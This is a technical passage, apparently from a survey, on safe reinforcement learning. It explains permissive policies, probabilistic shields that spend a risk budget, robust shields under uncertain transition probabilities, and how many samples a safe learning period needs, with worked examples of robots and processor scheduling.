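All four actions appear in at least one safe policy. But if the designers allow each of them for that reason, the permissive policy is {a, b} in s₀ and {c, d} in s₁, and a learner that obeys it may choose a and then c. (The paper prints the second set as {b, c}, but the sense requires {c, d}.)

Deleting either a or c solves the problem. This gives two safe permissive policies with three actions each, and neither contains the other, so no largest one exists. The safety requirement gives no reason to prefer either policy, but the choice matters for a learning period because the learner can't gather evidence about the action the designers delete.

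### Letting a solver choose

Junges and colleagues state the problem as a set of constraints and give it to a solver. For every state s and action a, a variable y(s, a) is true if the learner may take a in s. A second variable, p(s), is a number between 0 and 1 that serves as an upper bound on the probability of reaching a bad state from s. With λ for the limit and T for the transition probabilities, the constraints are:

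1. p(s₀) ≤ λ, so the bound at the initial state respects the limit.
2. In every state, y(s, a) is true for at least one action, so the learner always has something to do.
3. p(s) = 1 in every bad state.
4. If y(s, a) is true, then p(s) ≥ Σ T(s, a, s′) · p(s′), where the sum runs over all next states s′.

The fourth constraint requires that, for every allowed action, the bound at the current state is at least the average of the bounds at the next states. In the example, allowing c forces p(s₁) to be at least 0.6. Allowing a as well forces p(s₀) to be at least 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which contradicts the first constraint, so the solver can allow a or c but not both. Junges and colleagues prove that every solution of the constraints gives a safe permissive policy, and that every safe permissive policy of this kind corresponds to a solution.

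The definitions cover only policies that choose actions from the current state alone, but a learner changes its policy as it gathers experience, sometimes in the middle of a run. The bound still holds as long as the learner picks only allowed actions. The fourth constraint then ensures that the expected value of p after the next step is no higher than its current value. Applied at every step, this keeps the expected value of p at or below p(s₀), which is at most λ. If we treat a run that reaches a bad state as staying there, the probability that the learner has reached a bad state can't exceed the expected value of p, and so can't exceed λ, because p is 1 in bad states and never negative elsewhere.

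This argument does not depend on why the learner chose an action, so the learner may switch policies, choose at random or react to everything that has happened so far. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) relies on a related fact about opponents in games. If an opponent who remembers the whole run can break a bound of this type, so can one who looks only at the current state.

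The limit λ applies to a single run from the initial state, however long it lasts. If a learning period consists of many runs, the designers still have to divide the total risk among the runs.

### Why a list of forbidden combinations gets too long

Deleting c would also rule out safe policies, because c is harmless for a learner that chose b. Designers could instead keep both a and c and forbid only their combination. Junges and colleagues call such a combination a conflict set, and a list of all minimal conflict sets would describe every safe policy. However, they prove that this list can grow exponentially with the number of states.

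The proof uses a corridor of n states with a bad state at the far end. In each state, action b always moves the learner forward. Action a moves it forward with probability 0.5 and otherwise takes it out of the corridor to a harmless place. A policy that uses b in k of the states reaches the bad state with probability 0.5ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If the limit is 0.5 raised to the power n/2 + 1, a policy stays within it only by using b in fewer than half of the states. Using b in any n/2 states breaks the limit, so each set of n/2 states is a separate conflict. There are 6 such sets for n = 4, 184,756 for n = 20 and about 138 billion for n = 40.

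A designer can avoid the list by settling for one good permissive policy. Dräger and colleagues attach a penalty to each action that the policy forbids, with larger penalties for more useful actions, and look for the policy with the lowest total penalty. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. But their method finds better permissive policies as it runs, so designers can stop it early and use the best one so far.

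Counting allowed actions can also be misleading. Junges and colleagues found that highly permissive policies often confine the learner to few states. The solver can allow every action in a state that the learner never reaches, which raises the count without adding risk. They suggest counting only actions in reachable states, but their attempts to guide the solver toward this slowed it drastically. Their method computes several permissive policies in turn and lets the learner explore within each.

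All of this assumes exact transition probabilities. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) instead requires the fourth constraint to hold for every set of probabilities within given intervals. Checking only the extreme cases, where the probabilities are as close to the ends of their intervals as they can be, is enough, but the number of these cases can grow exponentially with the number of possible next states. A second version of the constraints avoids this growth by using linear-programming duality, which replaces a worst case over many possibilities with a few extra variables. In experiments on four kinds of problem, both versions allowed the same number of actions and handled models with hundreds of thousands of states.

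Huynh and colleagues illustrate the effect of uncertainty with a robot that must reach its goal with probability at least 0.65. It can take a fast action that succeeds with probability 0.78, give or take ε, or a more cautious one that it has to use twice. Only the fast action is allowed when ε is 0.1, but both are allowed when ε is 0.05. Under a probabilistic limit, evidence that narrows the intervals can therefore allow new actions, which never happens under the strict rule.

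### The lowest achievable risk

A learner that stored its choice in s₀ could determine whether it could safely take c in s₁. Junges and colleagues point out that memory would remove such conflicts in theory. With a risk budget, the learner needs to store only one number.

To use a budget, the designers must first know how much risk is unavoidable in each state. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines β(s) as the lowest probability of ever reaching a forbidden state that any policy can achieve from s. In a forbidden state, β(s) = 1. Everywhere else,

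β(s) = min over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · β(s′).

This equation can have several solutions, and β is the smallest. At the robot's depot, for example, taking the road leads back to the depot, so for this action the equation only requires the depot's risk to equal itself, which is true of any number. The correct risk is 0, because a robot that always takes the road never falls.

The usual way to find the smallest solution is value iteration, which starts with 1 in the forbidden states and 0 everywhere else, then applies the equation repeatedly. The values rise toward β from below, so stopping too soon can make a dangerous state look safe, the same mistake as a shield that doesn't look far enough ahead. On the robot's slope, the value 1 moves up from the bottom by one position per round. After two rounds, the top of the slope still has an estimated risk of 0, although a robot there is certain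 to fall.

The 2025 paper therefore builds its shield from an upper bound on β. The experiments use interval iteration, which computes a lower and an upper bound and stops when the two are close. The states with β = 0 are exactly the safe region, and when the permitted risk is zero, the shield is almost the same as the strict shield of Alshiekh and colleagues.

### Spending a risk budget

The learner starts with a budget p, the limit for the whole run. If even the safest policy has a higher risk than p, no shield can help. Otherwise the learner does two things at each step. It chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, and it assigns a new budget to every state that could come next. Two rules apply:

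- The budget for a next state may not be lower than the lowest achievable risk there.
- The expected next budget may not exceed the current budget.

If q is the current budget, x(a) the probability of choosing action a, and α(s′) the budget assigned to next state s′, the second rule reads

Σ x(a) · Σ T(s, a, s′) · α(s′) ≤ q,

where the first sum runs over actions and the second over next states. A forbidden state has a lowest achievable risk of 1, so its budget must be 1, and the full chance of landing there counts against q.

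Suppose the learner has a budget of 0.1 and two actions. One causes a violation with probability 0.15 and otherwise leads to a state where the learner can stay safe forever. The other always leads to such a state. The shield blocks the learner from choosing the risky action with certainty, because the expected next budget would be at least 0.15. But it allows the learner to choose between the two by tossing a fair coin, since the expected next budget can then be as low as 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075. The learner could even choose the risky action with probability two thirds, which would use the whole budget.

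With the fair coin, 0.025 of the budget is left over. The learner can pass this to the states in which no violation has occurred. The chance of reaching one of them is 0.925, so each can receive a budget of 0.025 / 0.925, or about 0.027.

Budgets also resolve the conflict between a and c. With the numbers from the table, a learner that starts with a budget of 0.3 and chooses a can have at most 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 left in s₁. Action c has a risk of 0.6 there, so the shield blocks it but allows d. If the learner chooses b instead, it can have up to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 in s₁, so the shield allows c as well. The designers don't have to delete either action or list any conflicts.

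Random mixtures also let the delivery robot sometimes take a third ledge trip within its 10% budget. Each trip has a 5% chance of a slip, which leaves about 0.28% after the second, so the robot may take a third with a probability of about 5.5%.

Such coin tosses respect the limit only on average over both outcomes. Once the coin has selected the risky action, the learner faces a 15% risk under a 10% limit. This may be good enough for the owner of 1,000 robots, because a fair coin leads to 75 violations on average and the limit permits 100. Someone standing next to a robot that has just drawn the risky action may still object to the 15% risk. Designers can forbid random mixtures, but Junges and colleagues note that a randomised safe policy may do better than every deterministic one.

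Dräger and colleagues had already shown that randomising makes permissive policies strictly more powerful. In one of their examples, a robot is allowed both "east" and "south" 50% of the time, only "south" 30% of the time and only "east" the other 20%, so it can go east at most 70% of the time. An ordinary permissive policy can only allow "east" without restriction or forbid it.

### What the budget rule guarantees

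*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that every policy that depends only on the current state and budget keeps the probability of a violation at or below p. The proof works like the one for the solver's bound, with the budget in place of p(s). The budget never rises in expectation and equals 1 after a violation, so the probability of a violation can't exceed the starting budget.

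A second theorem shows that if the shield uses the exact values of β, the best policy under the shield is also the safe-optimal policy. If the shield uses an upper bound on β instead, the reward of the best shielded policy approaches that of the safe-optimal policy as the bound gets tighter. This convergence requires that some policy have risk strictly below p. Otherwise, even a tiny overestimate of β could put the initial state over the limit, and no shield would exist.

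The solver's permissive policies have no comparable guarantee. Even the policy that allows the most actions may exclude an action that the safe-optimal policy requires.

The drawback is that the learner has to choose budgets as well as actions. A budget can take any value in a range, so the shielded problem has infinitely many states. According to the 2025 paper, this may slow learning.

Its experiments compare a shielded learner with three others on six simulated tasks. The shielded learner uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm. The others use plain PPO, PPO with a penalty for violations that adjusts during training, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which is designed to stay within a limit at each update. The table gives the main settings.

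| Task | States that matter for safety | Permitted risk per run | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming: keep a data buffer filled without using the fast connection too often | 462 | 0.1% | 25,000 |
| Grid with bombs, small version | 81 | 5% | 25,000 |
| Grid with bombs, large version | 900 | 5% | 100,000 |
| Crossing a bridge over lava, two versions | 400 | 1% | 200,000 |
| Pacman with one ghost | over 100,000 | 1% | 500,000 |

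The shielded learner stayed within the limit throughout training and testing on every task. On the bomb grids and the bridges, its average reward reached or nearly reached the maximum of 1. It usually learned slightly more slowly than plain PPO. The difference was much larger on the bridges, where the unshielded learner went straight across and the shielded one had to find the safe route.

The two algorithms that learn to respect a limit appeared to do so, but neither earned a high reward on every task. When the limit was relaxed to 50%, neither converged within a million steps on the bridges or the large bomb grid. However, the comparison favours the shield, because its designers gave it the true transition probabilities for everything that affects safety, while the other algorithms had to learn about danger from experience.

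### Budgets when the probabilities are uncertain

In 2026, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues removed the need for exact probabilities by extending the budget rule to robust MDPs, in which each transition probability is known only to lie in a given set. The expected next budget must now stay at or below the current one for the worst probabilities in those sets. If the risky action's chance of a violation is between 0.10 and 0.25 and the budget is 0.1, choosing it by a fair coin flip is no longer allowed, because the risk could be as high as 0.125. The learner may choose the risky action with a probability of at most 40%.

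They prove that a learner that has followed the shield so far always has an allowed way to continue, and that every policy the shield permits meets the safety requirement under all the probabilities in the sets. Unlike the 2025 theorem, this result explicitly covers policies that depend on the whole history of the run, so it applies directly to a learner that changes how it chooses actions during the run.

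How much reward the shield gives up depends on how accurately the designers compute β. Let e be the largest error in any state and m the gap between the permitted risk and the computed risk at the start. If the total reward of a run always lies between −B and B, the shield reduces reward by at most 2B · e / (e + m). With an error of 0.001 and a gap of 0.05, this is about 4% of B. This bound is relative to policies that are safe under every probability in the sets, so it doesn't include reward lost because the true probabilities are unknown.

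To build the sets, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sample every action in every state and compute a confidence interval for each transition probability. If they don't know the transition graph, they need to know the minimum transition probability, as Roderick and colleagues do. They then keep sampling until the probability left for unseen transitions is below this minimum, so no other transition can exist.

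A last theorem bounds the reward that the learner loses because the model is uncertain. The bound shrinks to zero as the model improves, but slowly. For example, if the discount factor is 0.99, some policy stays 5 percentage points below the permitted risk even in the worst case, and the probabilities in the sets can differ from the true ones by 0.001, the bound is about 90% of the range of possible rewards. Reducing the error to 0.00001 lowers the bound to about 9%, but this would take about 10,000 times as much data, because sampling errors typically shrink with the square root of the number of samples.

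In the experiments, the reward recovered with far less data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields on variants of media streaming, the bomb grid and Pacman. One shield used the true probabilities, one used point estimates, and two used learned intervals, one with knowledge of the transition graph and one without. The researchers took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state and set the overall confidence to 95%.

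With few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit, for instance in a version of Pacman where moves can go wrong. With somewhat more data, the robust shields met the limit but earned less reward than the shield built from the true probabilities. This gap became small as the number of samples grew. The shield built from point estimates often earned a high reward early on but frequently broke the limit at small and moderate sample sizes.

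Much of the evidence for safety still comes from the proofs. Each safety measurement averaged results over three training repetitions, with 15 test runs each, for a total of 45 runs. Even if all 45 were safe, the true chance of a violation could be as high as 6.4% at 95% confidence, which is above the 5% limit for ordinary Pacman. This many runs gives much stronger evidence for the tasks with a 50% limit.

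The software also uses a simpler rule than the theorems allow for dividing the remaining budget among the next states. The theorems let the learner choose whichever division earns the most reward, but the program raises each next state's budget by the same amount above that state's lowest achievable risk, up to a maximum of 1. In the coin example, this gives each safe state the budget of 0.027 calculated above. If the learner proposes a mixture of actions that exceeds its budget, the program substitutes a safe mixture computed in advance. These shortcuts preserve safety, but the learner may miss the safe-optimal policy if that policy requires saving budget for one particular state.

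Both kinds of shield become much easier to compute when the designers leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. In the 2026 version of Pacman, the map has 28 free cells, so the coins alone can be arranged in up to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) ways. The shield leaves out the coins and tracks only the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost, which takes 4,624 states.

For a physical robot, collecting the samples is the harder problem. A bomb grid with 225 states and five actions needs 22.5 million samples, or 20,000 for each action in each state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collect theirs in a simulator, where stepping on a bomb does no damage. A robot without a simulator would have to collect them during the learning period itself. It would start with the actions it can certify as safe from prior knowledge, then recompute the shield as the intervals narrow.

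## Deciding how long the learning period must be

The length of a learning period depends on how many samples the designers need, how often the learner can collect one safely, and how much risk each sample carries. If the designers need 1,000 samples and the learner collects one every 12 steps, the period lasts about 12,000 steps. If each sample carries a 0.001% risk of a violation, the risk over the period is at most 1%. Designers who can't accept this length or risk have to settle for a less accurate model or find a safer way to sample.

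*Safe Learning for Near Optimal Scheduling* calculates how many samples and steps learning requires for a processor with deadlines. Collecting the samples carries no risk, which makes this a good case to start with.

### Counting the samples

Several tasks share the processor and keep producing jobs. At every step, the scheduler either runs one job or leaves the processor idle. Jobs from hard tasks must always meet their deadlines, while jobs from soft tasks may miss theirs for a penalty. The designers know which job durations and times between arrivals are possible, but the learner must estimate how likely each is.

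Suppose a job can take one, two or three steps. The learner records the durations of m jobs and uses the observed frequencies as its estimates. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent samples strays from the true mean, limits the chance that one such estimate is off by ε or more to 2·exp(−2mε²). With r possible outcomes, the learner can let each estimate fail with probability δ/r, so the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. Solving 2·exp(−2mε²) ≤ δ/r for m gives

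m ≥ ln(2r/δ) / (2ε²).

For three outcomes, an error of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.05, m is 958, and that many jobs are enough. The study's Lemma 1 unnecessarily multiplies this by r to get 2,874 samples, as if the learner needed separate jobs for each outcome. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) point out in *What Are the Odds?* that the same samples can be used to estimate the probability of every outcome, since a job that takes two steps is also evidence about how often jobs take one or three.

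Halving the error tolerance ε quadruples the number of samples needed, while making the failure probability δ a hundred times smaller only about doubles it.

The lemma also assumes that every outcome has a probability above ε. Otherwise, an outcome could be missing from the learned model even if all the estimates were within ε of the truth. If one duration occurs in 0.1% of jobs, ε has to be below 0.001, and the lemma then requires more than 7 million samples.

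### From samples to steps

Theorem 1 in the study converts samples into steps for systems that have only soft tasks. For example, a system might have two soft tasks whose jobs arrive at most 10 steps apart, with up to three possible values for each duration and gap. The learner must then estimate four distributions with up to three outcomes each, or up to 12 probabilities. With 12 probabilities and the same tolerances as before, m rises to ln(24/0.05) / 0.005, or 1,235. The unnecessary factor of three raises this to 3,705 samples per distribution.

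The learner works on one task at a time and finishes every job that this task produces, recording durations and gaps together. Each sample takes at most 10 steps, so the period lasts

2 tasks × 10 steps × 3,705 samples = 74,100 steps.

Without the extra factor, it would last 24,700.

This number grows roughly in proportion to the number of tasks, although the number of states grows exponentially because each state records the remaining work, deadline and next arrival of every task. The learner knows that the tasks are independent, so it doesn't have to estimate the transitions between states one by one.

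### When hard tasks get in the way

Hard tasks are easy to learn about because any safe schedule finishes all their jobs, but learning about soft tasks can be impossible. Suppose a hard job arrives every four steps, takes two steps and has a deadline of two steps, and a soft job with the same deadline always arrives at the same time. The hard job occupies the processor until the soft job's deadline has passed. Although the processor is idle half the time, the learner never observes how long a soft job takes, however long the learning period lasts.

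The study therefore gives a condition, called "good for sampling", under which safe learning is possible. A system meets it if, for every soft task, the safe region contains a state where a new job of that task arrives and the scheduler can guarantee finishing it on time without endangering a hard deadline. Without this guarantee, the scheduler would record only the jobs that happened to finish, which would bias the estimates toward short durations.

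The learner then picks safe actions at random until it reaches such a state, finishes the job, and repeats. It will eventually reach one because the scheduler can get from any state in the safe region to any other. Theorem 2 shows that this method learns an accurate model with probability at least 1 − δ. But the time needed to reach such a state can be exponential in the number of tasks, so the theorem gives no practical value for N.

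One example in the study has a hard job that arrives every four steps, takes two steps and has a deadline of two steps. A soft job arrives every three steps, takes one or two steps and has the same deadline. The pattern repeats every 12 steps, in which four soft jobs arrive. One gets no processor time, two get a single step each, and only one is sure to finish. By Lemma 1, a distribution with two outcomes requires 1,754 samples at the usual tolerances, which takes 21,048 steps at one sample every 12 steps. It would take 5,262 steps if every soft job could finish. (A soft job that is unfinished after one step must need two, so a cleverer learner could use three of every four jobs.)

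For a useful bound in general, the study introduces a stronger condition, "good for efficient sampling". From anywhere in the safe region, the scheduler must be able to reach, within K steps, a state from which it can meet all the deadlines of the hard tasks and of one chosen soft task from then on. K must not grow faster than a polynomial in the size of the task system. Theorem 3 then bounds the length of the learning period by

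T + F · (T + K),

where F is the number of soft tasks and T is the number of steps that suffice for one round of sampling. With one hard task, two soft tasks, K = 50 and the other numbers as before, T is 39,480 and the period lasts 118,540 steps. Only 100 of these go on reaching the right states.

Both conditions depend only on what can happen, not on how likely it is, so designers can check them before the first step. The example with one usable job in 12 steps fails the stronger condition, but a direct count still gives a reasonable learning period for it.

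### An accurate model and a good schedule

When the learning period ends, the learner computes the best schedule for its model, using only actions that stay in the safe region. Because the safe region doesn't depend on probabilities, an unlucky set of samples can make the schedule worse but can't make it miss a hard deadline.

The schedule's cost is harder to bound because errors in separate tasks compound. One transition of the whole system can depend on the duration and next arrival of every task. With three tasks, that makes six distributions, and an error of 0.05 in each can become an error of 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 0.26, in a single transition.

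By Theorem 4, with probability at least 1 − δ, the schedule's average cost is within β of the lowest possible if the model's error is at most about β · p / (8n), where p is the smallest transition probability and n is the number of states. Unlike the bound in Theorem 3, this one depends on the number of states. Under Theorem 3, a system of four hard and 12 soft tasks that met the stronger condition could learn every distribution to within 0.05 in about 644,000 steps, plus the time to reach the right states. The largest system in the study has that many tasks and about 10³⁰ states. If β and p are both 0.1, Theorem 4 requires an error near 10⁻³³, which means more than 10⁶⁵ samples. The designers can learn an accurate model of each task in a practical time, but they get no useful guarantee on the cost of the schedule they compute from it.

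### What the scheduling experiments found

In the experiments, the researchers ended the learning period long before the guarantees applied, to see how fast the model converges in practice. For one hard and two soft tasks, the lowest cost computed from the learned model soon settled near the true optimum of about 0.06.

Computing an optimal schedule was then a bigger obstacle than learning the model. Storm, a program for analysing MDPs exactly, solved systems with up to about 100,000 states but ran out of time at a million. For larger systems, the researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a sample of possible futures from the current state and picks the action that does best in them. They restricted it to safe actions and compared it with deep Q-learning, with and without a shield. The table gives average costs for four of the 11 systems.

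| Tasks | States | Deep Q-learning, no shield | Deep Q-learning, shield | Tree search, safe actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hard, 2 soft | 10⁴ | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 1 hard, 3 soft | 10⁵ | missed a hard deadline | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 2 hard, 5 soft | 10¹⁰ | missed a hard deadline | 2.39 | 1.93 |
| 4 hard, 12 soft | 10³⁰ | missed a hard deadline | 2.68 | 1.20 |

Without a shield, deep Q-learning missed a hard deadline in six of the eight systems that had hard tasks. With a shield, it performed about as well as tree search on small systems but worse on large ones. For the largest systems, computing the full set of safe actions can take too long. This computation isn't needed under a rule that always serves the most urgent hard job first and serves soft jobs only when no hard job is waiting. On those systems, the rule raised the cost of tree search only from 1.2 to 1.3.

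In these 2020 results, the deep Q-learning program used a small network, with two layers of 64 units, and usually trained for 10,000 steps. On a system of 10 soft tasks, several million steps didn't help it much either. The comparison is weak evidence about what larger networks can learn today, but it shows that a short learning period can be enough when the designers already know the structure of the problem.

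### How loose worst-case bounds can be

The trouble with Theorem 4 begins well before 10³⁰ states. Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018), in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, prove a similar result for MDPs with unknown rewards between 0 and 1. Their Lemma 5 says that the best policy for the learned model loses at most ε in long-run average reward if the model has the right transition graph, its rewards are within ε/4 of the true ones, and the error in every transition probability is at most

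ε · p / (24n).

With 10 states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and an acceptable loss of 0.1, the error must be at most 0.01/240, or about 0.00004. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes 1/(2 × 0.00004167²), or roughly 290 million samples of each action in each state, before logarithmic factors. With two actions per state and a 5% failure probability, the total across all states and actions, including those factors, is 52 billion samples. A robot that took one step per second would need over 1,600 years to collect them.

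Even that assumes the robot can get to each state at any time. If it explores at random, Křetínský and colleagues can guarantee in general only that it reaches a particular state and tries a particular action within 10 steps with probability at least (0.1/2)¹⁰, which is about one in 10 trillion. The probability is nearly that low in a corridor where a single wrong move sends the robot back to the start. A robot that plans its route does far better, which is why the scheduling study requires a short path to the useful states.

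These numbers are large because the lemma must hold for the worst MDP of a given size, where small errors build up over a long run. Other problems are far easier. Suppose a learner chooses between two levers, each of which gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability. Pulling each lever 877 times is enough to estimate both probabilities to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The lever it then picks is at most 0.1 worse than the better one.

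Part of the excess also comes from crude statistics. Meggendorfer and colleagues replace Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to any bounded quantity, with intervals designed for proportions. They also skip estimates they don't need. When an action has two possible outcomes, for example, estimating one probability gives the other. If the question is whether the system can reach a goal, the exact probabilities of moving within a group of states don't matter as long as every state in the group can be reached from every other. In their experiments, such changes reduced the number of samples by a factor of up to 100.

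The learning period can be shorter still if designers ask only for a good policy, rather than an accurate model of everything. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies runs of H steps with a limit on expected cost. If the returned policy may exceed the limit by ε, the paper's algorithm needs about S·A·H³/ε² runs, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and ε is also the permitted loss in reward. With 10 states, two actions, 10-step runs and a permitted loss of 1 out of a possible 10, this is 20,000 runs, or 200,000 steps. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, and a 10-step run is easier to analyse than an endless one, but the result is still far below 52 billion.

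Guaranteeing that the returned policy never exceeds the limit takes more runs, about S·A·H⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the distance between the limit and the expected cost of the safest policy. The same example takes 2 million runs if ζ is 1 and 200 million if ζ is 0.1. This guarantee covers only the returned policy, so the learner may still break the limit while it gathers the data.

Some of this learning time is unavoidable, even with better algorithms. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) proves that some MDPs require a minimum number of samples before any learner can reliably return an exactly safe policy, even if every reward is zero and the learner can try any action in any state at will. That minimum is proportional to the number of state-action pairs and quadruples when the safety margin halves.

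### Why trial and error can't certify a rare danger

So far, each sample has cost time. On the ledge, each sample can also cost a robot.

Suppose the designers want to show with 95% confidence that q, the chance of a slip on one crossing, is at most 0.001. The robot crosses n times without falling. If q were 0.001 or more, the chance of such a clean record would be at most 0.999ⁿ, so the designers need 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05. This gives n = 2,995. (Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 million crossings for the same conclusion, so the choice of statistics matters a great deal for rare events.)

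But a robot with q equal to 0.001 falls at least once in 2,995 crossings with probability 1 − 0.999²⁹⁹⁵, which is 95%. Both numbers come from the same equation. A clean record is convincing only because a robot at the limit would probably have fallen by then. Spreading the crossings over many robots doesn't reduce the expected number of falls, which is about three.

If the whole learning period may carry at most a 5% risk of a fall and q is 0.001, the robot can make only 51 crossings. If it completes all 51 without a fall, the designers can conclude with 95% confidence only that q is below 0.057. To complete all 2,995 crossings within the 5% risk, the robot would need a q of about one in 58,000, which is 58 times lower than the 0.001 limit the designers are trying to prove.

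Some methods allow safety violations during the learning period in order to collect samples. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner has an estimation phase in which each run may exceed the safety limit by at most d, and with high probability every later run respects the limit. If the phase lasts t runs, the total excess is at most d · t. That may be acceptable when a violation means using a little too much energy, but not when a single fall would destroy a robot.

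### Ways around the limit

This limit doesn't affect the scheduling study because its designers know beforehand which schedules could miss a hard deadline. For the ledge, designers need another source of knowledge about the danger.

Knowing how a fall happens can reduce the number of dangerous trials needed. Suppose the ledge has a handrail, and the robot falls only if it slips and the rail gives way at the same moment. If the two events are independent and each has a chance of at most 3.16%, the chance of both is at most 0.1%. Engineers can test them separately, with the robot on a safety line and the rail in a workshop. Establishing each limit with 97.5% confidence takes 115 trials without a failure, so 230 harmless trials replace 2,995 dangerous ones, with a combined confidence of at least 95%. This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which is wrong if ice both makes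 the robot slip and weakens the rail.

Roderick and colleagues assume a known minimum transition probability, but this helps less here than it seems to. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 5%, then after 59 crossings without a slip, we can be 95% confident that the robot can't slip at all. This test is much shorter, but a robot that can slip has at least a 95% chance of slipping during it.

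In a simulator, falls do no damage, so 2,995 crossings are easy to run, but they only bound q for the simulated ledge. If the designers know that the real q is at most 0.0005 higher than the simulated one, they can conclude from 5,990 simulated crossings without a fall that the simulated q is at most 0.0005 and the real q is at most 0.001. It is hard to know the gap so precisely. Comparing falls in the simulator with falls on the real ledge would bring back the original problem of testing on the real ledge, so the designers have to derive the bound from something they can measure safely, such as the friction of the surface.

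Designers can also reduce the risk of testing by counting warning events instead of falls. Suppose that the robot always wobbles before it falls and that it recovers from 95% of wobbles. After 2,995 crossings without a wobble, the designers can be 95% confident that the chance of a wobble per crossing is at most 0.001, and the chance of a fall can't be higher. A robot at this limit would almost certainly wobble during the test, but its chance of falling would be about 14%, compared with 95% before. This works only if the robot can't fall without wobbling first, and a sudden gust of wind could knock it over without warning. The robot must also be able to recover after the warning. A slip on the ledge comes before every fall, but counting slips wouldn't reduce the risk because nothing can stop the slide.

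If none of these sources is available, the designers can't test the ledge enough to justify using it while staying within a small risk budget, so the robot should stay on the road.

### A fixed number of steps or a measured error

Designers can calculate N in advance, as in the scheduling theorems, or let the learner stop once its measured error is small enough. A fixed N is easier to plan for because it shows how long the risk will last. But it has to allow for the worst case, so it can be thousands of times longer than necessary.

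To decide when to stop from a measured error, the learner collects some data, computes an interval for each transition probability, and works out the lowest and highest value that the best policy could have within those intervals. If the two values are close enough, learning ends. Otherwise, the learner collects more data. With this method, parts of the MDP that hardly affect the result need very few samples. The estimated value alone isn't a reliable sign that learning can stop. In the scheduling experiments, the cost computed from the learned model rose and fell as data arrived and was sometimes lower than the true optimum.

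A 95% interval is reliable for a sample size fixed beforehand, but a learner that computes a new interval after every batch, and stops as soon as one looks good, has many chances to be wrong. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) finds this problem in most earlier methods of this kind and compares it to repeating an experiment until the result looks right. The paper proves that for the usual types of interval, an unlimited series of checks can be certain to include at least one interval that misses the true value.

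The simplest fix is to divide the failure probability δ among the checks, but a careless division can prevent the learner from ever stopping. Suppose it checks after every 1,000 samples and gives each check half the failure probability of the one before. The confidence intervals from Hoeffding's inequality then never get narrower than about ±1.9 percentage points, because the logarithm of the inverse failure probability grows in proportion to the number of samples. A learner that waits for ±1 point would never stop. The intervals do shrink to zero if the learner doubles the number of samples between checks each time, or if it reduces the failure probability more slowly than by a constant factor per check.

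Kueffner and colleagues recommend confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold for all sample sizes at once, so the learner can check after every sample whether it can stop. Together with other improvements, these reduced the number of samples by an average factor of 50 over the previous best method. Their learner could visit unsafe states and restart from the beginning, so a learning period on a physical robot can use their statistics but not their way of exploring. Confidence sequences also don't solve the problem of rare dangers, because the guarantee still requires knowing the transition graph or a minimum probability.

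If the learner stops based on its measured error, the length of the period is not known in advance, but the safety guarantee has to cover all of it. Designers can combine the two methods by setting a maximum N from the risk budget and letting the learner stop earlier if its error is small enough. For example, a total risk of 5% and a risk of 0.001% per sample give a maximum of 5,000 samples. The learner should stop only in the safe region, so it may have to finish a manoeuvre first, and the maximum must allow for this. If the learner reaches the maximum while its error is still too large, the period has been safe but has not produced enough data for a final policy that can run alone. The designers then have to keep the shield or return to the baseline policy.

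## Exploring within the limits

At each step of the learning period, the learner looks up the allowed actions for its current state, takes one and records what happens. This data should eventually justify allowing more actions, but strict limits can prevent the learner from collecting the data it needs. Even if the designers accept a 5% risk of a fall, the delivery robot stays on the road, because without data on the ledge they can't rule out a high chance of a slip. The ledge stays blocked even after a million trips on the road, because those trips provide no data about it.

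Brorholt and colleagues found that, in practice, a cautious shield may close off large parts of an environment from the start, even where every action is safe. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* describes the same conflict between safety and exploration, in which a learner that runs only policies already known to be safe may not gather enough data to find the best safe policy. Designers can let the learner break the limits occasionally, or look for a kind of limit that allows rare trials of risky actions.

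### Recomputing the shield as data arrive

Adaptive probabilistic shielding, the method of Brorholt and colleagues, takes the first way out. The designers know the transition graph and the unsafe states but not the probabilities. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the data so far and compute a shield from the estimate.
2. Run a fixed number of episodes, by default 1,000, under this shield. The learner updates its policy and counts how often each action leads to each next state.
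3. Return to step 1 until the training budget runs out.

In step 2, the learner picks a random action 5% of the time from the full set, including actions that the shield blocks. In a variant that drew only from allowed actions, the learner stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route, and it missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

The random actions collect data from the ledge, but nothing protects the robot when it takes them. With two actions to choose from, it crosses a blocked ledge on about one step in 40. At that rate, 3,000 crossings take about 120,000 steps, and if the robot slips on 1% of crossings, it falls about 30 times. That is acceptable in a simulator that restarts after each fall.

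### Three estimates of the same risk

Brorholt and colleagues compare three ways to turn counts into probabilities.

The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimator gives a single number. It adds w − 1 imaginary observations of every possible outcome to the real ones and computes the frequencies. The experiments use w = 10, so a ledge with no data has an estimated slip probability of 9/18, or 50%.

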